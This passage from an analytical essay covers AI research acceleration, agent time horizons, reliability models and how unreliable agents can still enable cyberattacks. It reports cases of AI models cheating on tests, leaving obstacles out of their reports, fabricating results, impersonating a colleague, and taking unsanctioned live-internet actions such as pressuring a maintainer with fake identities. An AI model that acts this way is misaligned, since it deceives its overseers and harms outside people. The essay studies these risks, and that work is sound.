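1. **Better software has to provide all of the extra speed.** Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and what she calls compute multipliers, which are better algorithms and designs that get more out of the same computing power. Training compute did not grow any faster than before, so the multipliers must make up the whole difference. Suppose that compute and software each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two units to four, with compute still contributing one, requires three units from software. If software had contributed twice as much as compute, it would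 need to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. **Researchers also need compute for experiments.** A new idea has to be tested, so faster thinking removes only one of the limits on research. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. She gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so software progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If only labour increases, it must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
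3. **The easy ideas run out sooner.** Each improvement takes more work to find than the last. In the past, a growing staff and growing compute roughly made up for this. At double the pace, Anthropic uses up ideas faster, but it still hires people at about the old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary gain in labour at about 10 times.

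She means that it is as if each researcher could think, read and type ten times as fast. This is different from giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Hiring more people might never have achieved the same thing.

The logic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the second step. The table shows how much more labour different speed-ups in software progress would require if labour's weight were lower or higher than Cotra's 0.5. It does not account for ideas running out.

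| Speed-up in software progress | Labour's weight 0.3 | Labour's weight 0.5 (Cotra) | Labour's weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 2.5 times | 21 times | 6.3 times | 3.7 times |
| 3 times | 39 times | 9 times | 4.8 times |

Nobody knows the right weight for Anthropic, and the uncertainty in METR's own figure matters just as much. If compute and software used to contribute equally to progress, then on Cotra's weights an overall speed-up of 1.3 times would require only about 2.6 times the labour, and a speed-up of 3 times would require 25 times the labour.

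Two further assumptions are easier to miss. The first is that compute for experiments grew no faster than before. METR ruled out faster growth only for training compute, and if Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute for experiments, they needed less help from AI. The second is that each point on the AECI represents the same multiplication of effective compute, so that gaining twice as many points a year means twice the progress in Cotra's sense. This may be roughly true, but it isn't guaranteed, because the index is built from test scores.

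Cotra calls her tenfold figure very uncertain and notes that it is surprisingly close to the staff's estimate of 12. The agreement is weak evidence, because her method could easily have produced 3 or 25 and METR puts little trust in the polls. The safer conclusion is that a doubling of overall progress, if AI is the main cause, requires a considerably larger change in how researchers work.

### Does the speed-up feed itself?

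Whether an intelligence explosion is likely depends on how quickly research speeds up compared with how quickly its problems get harder. Cotra's third step covers one side of that comparison. In METR's notes, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

An invented example shows how much the size of the speedup matters. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes six months, and each doubling makes the next one take 50% more work. If each doubling also speeds up research by 40%, the next one takes 1.5 ÷ 1.4 = 1.07 times as long, so progress gradually slows and ten doublings take almost seven years. If it speeds up research by 60%, the next one takes 1.5 ÷ 1.6 = 0.94 times as long, so progress keeps accelerating and ten doublings take a little under four years.

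Early on, the two cases would be almost impossible to tell apart. The second doubling would take 6.4 months in one and 5.6 in the other, and the error in METR's measurement is far larger than that difference. So even if METR is right that the rate of progress has doubled, no one can yet know whether it will keep accelerating. Naam, who argues that no explosion is imminent, could accept the doubling and still expect the new rate to hold steady.

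The example also shows that a loop can sustain itself and still be slow. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year. In the example, each doubling would have to triple the speed of research for an unlimited number of doublings to fit into a single year. The productivity gain reported in the staff polls doubled in a few months, which may be a sign of strong feedback, but the polls are too weak as evidence to support such a forecast.

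METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress over the next 12 months, and it thinks there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. This counts against the view that the process is about to stall. But METR also wrote that its understanding of the obstacles changed several times as it learned more, and that it is not confident in its assessment.

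Forecasts of full automation still differ by years. In February 2026, Kwa described a simple model in METR's notes that predicted 99% automation of AI research around 2032. After the November report, thezvi quoted Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's data on automated research and found it plausible that automation would be nearly complete by the end of 2027. Todd's forecast depends on the last and hardest parts of research being automated as steadily as the first ones were, and METR's findings about what AI can do alone give some reason to doubt that.

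### Who does the research?

METR found no model building its own successor. According to McCandlish's statement, printed by ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. That conclusion deserves as much attention as the doubling. It also fits the study of unpublished NeurIPS papers that Salvaggio cites, in which agents could handle the engineering but not the research.

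Ball judges this to be weak rather than strong recursion, partly because METR refers to "well-specified tasks". In Hyperdimensional, he asks who specifies the tasks, and suspects it is usually human researchers following goals set by managers.

Ball is probably right about that, but the phrase does not support him. In METR's finding, the well-specified tasks test how good the finished models are, and are not the jobs that Anthropic's researchers give AI while building those models. A model created with no human help could also be tested on well-specified tasks. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them, which is much better evidence for Ball's conclusion.

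OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released to the public. The company's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach the threshold. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) explains the category as the ability to speed up the development of new AI. A model can have that ability while people remain in charge. OpenAI has also written that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today", in a blog post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

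These are OpenAI's statements about itself, and no outside group has examined its research as closely as METR examined Anthropic's. But they agree with METR's findings, and it would be odd for OpenAI to give its own model an undeserved worrying rating.

The line between assistance and autonomy may also become harder to draw. If Cotra is roughly right that AI lets each researcher do ten days' work in one, then each human decision covers far more work than before, and people have less time to look at each piece. They come to depend on what the AI tells them, and if its reports are incomplete, they can be formally in charge of a research project without knowing how it is going. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

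The claim that AI cannot improve itself is still true, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, if it means that no AI system has yet designed and built a better successor without people. But people usually make the claim to reassure others that AI will not become much more capable any time soon. It no longer supports that conclusion, because Anthropic appears to have doubled its pace with people still directing the research.

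This matters most for premise 3 of the argument from present limits, which holds that AI systems will go on lacking some dangerous ability for the period in question. If someone had judged in October 2025 that the ability was four years away at the pace of progress up to then, it would be two years away at twice that pace. It would be about three years away at METR's low figure of 1.3 times that pace, and sixteen months away at its high figure of 3 times. Any further rise in the pace would shorten these times.

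## How reliably do AI agents finish long tasks?

The usual reason for expecting agents to fail at long tasks is that errors compound. Suppose a job has N steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of earlier steps, and any failure ruins the job. The job then succeeds with probability p^N. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a 10-step job 90% of the time, a 69-step job slightly less than half the time, and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. If serious harm takes hundreds of steps, this seems to strongly support premise 2 of the argument from present limits, that AI systems lack the ability they would need to cause it.

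The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out recovery. A programmer who mistypes a command usually gets an error message, tries again, and loses only a minute. Suppose an agent with 99% accuracy notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes. It then makes a fatal mistake at only one step in a thousand and can go 693 steps before its chance of success falls to one half, about ten times as far as it could without repairs. We can infer little about long jobs from accuracy per step unless we also know how well the agent recovers.

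When agents fail, they have often had what they needed to recover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error.

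In one reported run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The p^N formula does not account for this kind of failure either, because the steps were not independent and the first mistakes made every later step useless.

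Wang and colleagues cannot say how often agents recover, because they left out runs in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed. They also had Claude, an AI model, do the annotation. Some failures were not really the agents' fault. A simple text search showed that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

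### METR's time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a task's length in human working time rather than steps. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

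A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person. The agent's own working time is usually shorter, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR does not count a long list of short tasks as one long task, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Horizons have grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's 50% estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's first paper on horizons, in 2025, found that they doubled every seven months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) puts the doubling time at four months. Even people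 who follow the trend closely have guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a forecast Cotra made in January 2026 that the horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate came only weeks later.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and has nothing to do with reliable performance. The 80% horizons are indeed much shorter:

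| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at least 4 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the figures for the other two models come from several reports of METR's results. METR tested Mythos on a larger set of tasks than the original set it used for Opus 4.5 and the third model.

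Marcus is right about present systems, but his objection gives less support to premise 3, that the limits will last. In its 2025 paper, METR found almost the same doubling time for the 80% horizon (213 days) as for the 50% horizon (212 days). If both now double every four months, a gap between the two horizons as wide as Opus 4.5's amounts to about 14 months of progress.

Marcus also asks for data at 95% or 99% reliability. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. For example, if 2% of the tasks had faulty scoring that rejected correct answers, even a perfect agent could not score 99%. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, but it has not measured this.

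### How far to trust the newest figures

METR warns that any horizon estimate above 16 hours is unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are that long, and Cotra says the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." With an interval that wide, the apparent jump in early 2026 could be partly chance.

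Cheating makes it harder to measure how long a task an AI agent can finish. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon could be anywhere from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated. METR considers none of these values a reliable measure of what the model can do.

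This noise could make the figures too high or too low, but other problems mostly make them too high. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and agents do worse on messier tasks. The people who set the human times were also new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner.

Agents look less impressive on real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

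METR has since added harder tests, including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (summarised by Newsroom America). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

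These results support the sceptic's case more than the complaint about the 50% bar does, because a long project usually involves deciding what to do as well as doing it. But they may not apply to every harmful project. It is fairly easy to check whether a computer break-in has succeeded, for example, and agents are strongest at tasks like that.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

To estimate from an agent's 50% horizon how likely it is to finish a much longer or shorter task, we need to know how the risk of failure changes with task length. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant for each minute a person would need to do the task. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent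 with a one-hour half-life would have a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task, 25% for a two-hour task and about 6% for a four-hour task.

This is the same compounding of errors, but per minute instead of per step. It fits a task made of many small parts that must all go right, however the task is divided. It also implies that high reliability is only possible on very short tasks. The 99% horizon would be about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, just as 69 steps that each succeed 99% of the time will all succeed only about half the time. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would divide the horizon by about ten.

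Ord found that this model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, and he took that as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People seemed to follow a different pattern. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, and still above 20% at 12 hours. (Ord wrote that a constant hazard would predict 6% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, which leaves only 0.4%. The contrast is larger than he said.)

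Gus Hamilton then tried a more flexible model, the Weibull distribution. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t is 0.5^((t/h)^k). When the shape k is 1, the hazard is constant and this is Ord's model. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and when k is above 1, it rises. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Adding a parameter always makes a model fit at least as well, but k was below 1 so consistently that Ord was persuaded, and he withdrew his constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

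The table shows how much depends on k.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.6 (AI agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Success at four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Success at 16 times the 50% horizon | 0.002% | 2.6% | 14% |
| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/3.1 | 1/6.6 | 1/21 |
| 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/69 | about 1/1,160 | about 1/93,000 |

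If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a constant hazard, it is 99% reliable on tasks of up to about ten minutes and finishes a 48-hour task 6% of the time. With a shape of 0.6, it is 99% reliable only up to about 37 seconds, but it finishes the 48-hour task 20% of the time. Dependable work is therefore harder than Ord's first model suggested, and occasional long successes are more common. This should discourage anyone who wants an agent to run a payroll, but it gives little reassurance where one success is enough to do harm.

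The choice of model also affects the forecast of when agents will become highly reliable. If horizons keep doubling every four months, the 99% horizon will reach the length of today's 50% horizon in about two years with a constant hazard, and in about three years and five months with a shape parameter of 0.6.

OpenAI's research tasks allow a rough check on different data. In October its agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours. For tasks twice as long, a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.46², or 21%, and a shape of 0.6 predicts 31%. OpenAI reports 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. For March, the same two predictions are 5% and 11%, and the reported rate is 13%. These results fit a constant hazard badly, though they are OpenAI's own estimates and its longer tasks may differ in kind from its shorter ones.

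This evidence doesn't establish the 99% horizon, because any estimate of it depends mostly on the choice of curve. Neither model closely fits the 50% and 80% horizons in the first table. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon is 1/3.9 of the 50% horizon, close to the prediction of a constant hazard, while for Opus 4.5 it is 1/10.7, even lower than a shape of 0.6 predicts. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. That would raise the 37 seconds in the example to about 12 minutes.

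### Why the curve cannot show what happens within a task

If the average success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, that may not show that agents become less likely to fail as they go on. For example, if half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 10% chance of failure every hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance, an agent finishes 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks, a relative drop of 24%. Going from four hours to five lowers the success rate by only 13%, because almost all the successes at that length are on easy tasks.

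Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao made it precise in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026). If differences between tasks can take any form, the k fitted to the averages is only a lower bound on the k within each task. A fitted value of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, and collecting more data of the same kind would not help determine which.

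Repeated runs of a task can help estimate how reliably an agent would finish a longer one. If a task carries a total risk H, one run succeeds with probability e^(−H). Two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2H), which is also the chance of finishing a task with twice the risk. If the hazard is constant, twice the risk means twice the length. If the hazard rises within a task, a smaller increase in length doubles the risk, and if it falls, a larger one is needed. In general, the length must grow by a factor of 2^(1/k), where k is the hazard's shape parameter. This factor is 2 for a constant hazard (k = 1), 3.2 for k = 0.6 and 1.4 for k = 2. Zhao proves that this relation still holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks, provided that the mix does not change with length.

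In an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, an agent's 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of about 2.4 if the agent has to succeed four times out of four. A model with a constant hazard predicts a factor of 4, and one with a shape parameter of 0.6 predicts a factor of 10, so agents repeat their successes more often than either model predicts.

Zhao's own reanalysis of METR's runs gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Zhao found no clear evidence in any of the main tests that the hazard falls within a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older dataset, the results suggest that it rises on average, as it would if mistakes built on one another. In the newer dataset, the result depends on how METR got the human times. Nine of the ten strongest models show a rising hazard when all tasks are included, but none does when the analysis includes only tasks that people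 completed while being timed.

The conclusion also assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that a two-hour task behaves like a longer version of a one-hour task. The data are not enough to verify either assumption. If the second is wrong, the same numbers could mean that the time a task takes a human is a loose guide to its difficulty, and that an agent nearly always solves some two-hour tasks and nearly always fails at others. Zhao thinks telling the two explanations apart would require experiments with the same task at several lengths.

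The 20% in the earlier table is still a reasonable estimate of average success at four times the horizon, whichever explanation is right. But the explanation affects what that average means for a particular task. An agent might have a one-in-five chance at every task of that length, or it might succeed almost every time on one-fifth of them.

Whether an agent finishes a long task seems to depend partly on the task and partly on chance. METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a low average success rate on long tasks does not show that an agent is unlikely to complete a given harmful one, because that task could be among those it nearly always finishes. The task could also be one it never finishes, in which case running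 the agent again would not help.

### Has reliability kept up with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues tested reliability more directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They evaluated 14 models on two benchmarks, using twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

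This is compatible with METR's finding that the 80% horizon has grown as fast as the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon rises whenever agents master longer tasks, but consistency, as Rabanser and colleagues measure it, can stay flat. For example, an agent might always succeed at one task, succeed half the time at a second and never succeed at a third. Their formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, so the tasks score 1, 0 and 1. A better agent might always succeed at the first two and succeed half the time at the third, for scores of 1, 1 and 0. The average success rate has risen from 50% to 83%, but average consistency is still 0.67. A flat consistency score may therefore mean only that agents are now erratic on harder tasks than before.

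That reply works only for consistency. METR's horizons measure almost nothing about the other three dimensions, because METR repeats each task under the same conditions and records whether the agent succeeded. A horizon doesn't show whether the agent would cope with changed instructions, whether it can tell that it is failing, or how much damage it does when it fails. The agent that renamed its chat account did badly on the last two. It reported for 81 turns that a reply was on its way, and it never restored the account's name.

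Of these dimensions, robustness probably supports premise 2 the most. An agent that breaks into a practice network under fixed conditions may do much worse against a real one, where the software is unfamiliar and people may be changing the defences during the attack.

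## Can a system that usually fails still cause serious harm?

An agent that completes a harmful task only one time in 20 is unreliable, but the person running it may be free to try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 5%, 14 attempts give a slightly better than even chance of success, and 50 attempts give a 92% chance.

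If an agent has a small chance p of succeeding on each attempt, it needs about 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of at least one success. An attacker can therefore make up for an agent that is ten times less reliable by running it ten times as often. Whether that is practical depends partly on how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer. On a task 16 times as long as its 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), an agent needs 27 attempts for an even chance if its hazard, the risk of failing at each moment, declines as Hamilton estimated. It needs about 45,000 if its hazard is constant.

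A system can cause serious harm without being reliable if one success is enough and each attempt takes little time or money. Premise 1 of the argument from present limits is therefore false for this kind of harm.

### Failures that share a cause

Real attempts are often not independent. Suppose an agent can always break into 5% of networks and can never break into the other 95%. Its average success rate is still 5%, but 50 attempts on one network are no more likely to succeed than a single attempt. Attempts on 50 different networks, chosen at random, have a 92% chance of at least one success. This kind of unreliability is therefore much better protection against an attacker who needs one particular target, such as a spy who wants one ministry's files, than against an attacker who will accept any target, such as a criminal stealing money from companies.

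A weakness in a model can protect people from harm even when many copies are running. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so it is wrong to estimate the chance that they all fail by multiplying their separate probabilities of failure. If a harmful task requires a step that no copy of the model can do, a thousand copies will all fail at that step.

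### What detection changes

The first formula also assumes that failing has no consequences. In practice, a failed break-in may set off an alarm and let the defenders shut the attacker out. Suppose each failure ends the campaign with probability d. Every attempt then has one of three results:

- It succeeds, with probability p.
- It fails and ends the campaign, with probability (1 − p)d.
- It fails and nobody stops the attacker, who tries again.

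The third result puts the attacker back at the start, so the chance of eventual success depends on how likely the first result is compared with the second. That chance is p / (p + (1 − p)d).

| Success rate of one attempt (p) | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 30% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 60% | 99% | 94% | 75% | 60% |

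Defenders have better than even odds of stopping an agent before it succeeds if they notice and stop its failures more often than it succeeds. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, that means stopping more than one failure in 19. The table also shows that the danger added by better reliability depends on how often defenders stop failures. If failures almost always pass unnoticed, raising the success rate from 30% to 60% makes little difference, because the attacker was going to succeed anyway. If defenders stop half of all failures, the same improvement raises the chance of eventual success from 46% to 75%.

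Defenders may do better than the formula predicts, because they can also interrupt an attempt that was about to succeed. If they stop half of these attempts, and stopping one ends the campaign, every figure in the table halves. An attacker with a limited budget will also eventually give up.

But it is a strong assumption that detection ends the campaign, because an attacker shut out by one company can move on to the next. At p = 5% and d = 50%, a campaign against one target succeeds only 9.5% of the time, but separate campaigns against 50 targets have a 99% chance of at least one success. This calculation assumes that the first company's defenders do not warn the others. Since a warning could lower the attacker's chances, they have good reason to share one.

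Nobody knows the real value of d for AI attacks, and it must vary a lot between organisations. Some evidence suggests that d is not tiny. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that current AI attack tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. But Google's researchers expect the tools to become stealthier, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*.

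Failures can also take up attention defenders need to catch other failures. TechRadar reports that hundreds of supposed demonstrations of attacks appeared after the developers of PHP, a widely used programming language, released security fixes in October 2026. The demonstrations did not work and were probably AI-generated, but defenders still had to check them.

### When unreliability protects

An AI system's unreliability gives protection when attempts are few, expensive, difficult or conspicuous, or when they all fail for the same reason. An attacker who needs rare materials, or who gets only one chance before the police arrive, cannot rely on a 5% success rate. Unreliability gives much less protection when attempts are cheap and easy, failures go unnoticed, success is easy to recognise, or partial success is itself harmful.

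Computer break-ins often meet those last four conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a recent test of simulated break-ins in which the cheaper of two successful models cost a median of $168 a run. At that price, 50 runs would cost $8,400. Attackers may not need much skill either. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports a November 2026 FBI warning that criminals were using a freely available AI tool that lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once.

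An unreliable agent may also be wrong about whether it succeeded, so anyone using it to cause harm needs an easy way to check its claims. Suppose an agent makes 50 attempts at a 5% success rate and falsely claims success in a fifth of its failures. On average it will report 12 successes, of which two or three are real. If the agent claims to have found working passwords, a criminal can test all 12 in minutes. If each claim takes weeks of laboratory work to check, the false ones could make the whole project fail. Present unreliability is therefore more reassuring for harms that require slow physical experiments than for harms that require only a computer.

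Partial success matters because many attacks do damage long before they reach their final goal. An intruder who never gains full control of a hospital's network may still copy its patient records.

### An espionage campaign with false successes

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to spy on organisations, and attributed the operation to the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including major technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". If a handful means about five, the campaign failed against about five in six of its targets and still gave the group access to several important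 networks.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check all its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks, and it is probably right, but the checking seems to have taken little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of the AI's work.

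According to Anthropic, the group's sustained activity eventually exposed it, and the company banned its accounts over the following ten days. Repeated attempts made the operation easier to notice, but detection ended the campaign only after some intrusions had succeeded.

Anthropic is the only source for most of these details, and it can only see how people use its own model. It does not report how many attempts the group made on each organisation, so we cannot estimate p or d from the case. The case is still good evidence that an AI system can do most of the work in a harmful operation while failing often and misreporting its results.

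### What simulated attacks measure

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how often models succeed at attacking simulated company networks. The first simulation, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

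A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The table includes these results and those from a harder network, Zero Energy, which AISI published in December.

| Report | Model | Simulated network | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
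| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts usually fails, but five independent attempts would give it an 83% chance of at least one success. Chance could easily explain the rise from 3 to 6 successes between the two versions. With ten attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and 6 successes with a rate from 26% to 88%.

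The bigger problem is that the tests measure p but not d. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered alerts. AISI also gave the models access to the network at the start. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it was inside. AISI could not tell from these tests whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

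Zero Energy answers part of that objection. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs, including a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra that an unrelated technical fault cut short. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%, but neither model usually fails at this task.

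The test still leaves out much of what protects a real organisation. Help Net Security lists several of AISI's caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to its alarms. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because it thinks the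 models can do more than it observed.

The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved Zero Energy, so running it many more times might well have achieved nothing. The two newer models solved it in every completed run. This suggests that new models can end the protection a defender has when every attempt fails for the same reason. A defender relying on that protection here would not have seen the success rate rise gradually beforehand.

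### Harm through error

In the cases discussed so far, someone intended the harm, and the agent's failures made it harder to carry out. An agent can also cause harm that nobody intended, and then its unreliability is the source of the danger.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* gives the example of a maintenance assistant that finds an outdated procedure, which a language model presents as current and a technician follows. No single part of the system appears to have broken, but the technician has performed the wrong procedure on a machine. The paper also lists agents that retry without limit and agents with broader permissions than their work requires. It recommends instructing an agent as carefully as a junior operator but giving it no more authority than unknown software.

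The arithmetic is different for accidents, because one serious error among a huge number of successful tasks may be enough to cause serious harm. Suppose agents carry out 20 million tasks a day and make a serious mistake once in every million, which comes to 20 serious mistakes a day. If developers then halve the error rate and people respond by giving the agents three times as much work, the number rises to 30. Unreliability may reduce deliberate misuse, but it also causes accidents, and any judgment of its effect on safety has to include both.

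How bad an accident can be depends mostly on what the agent can reach. In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on simulated networks. The models had internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

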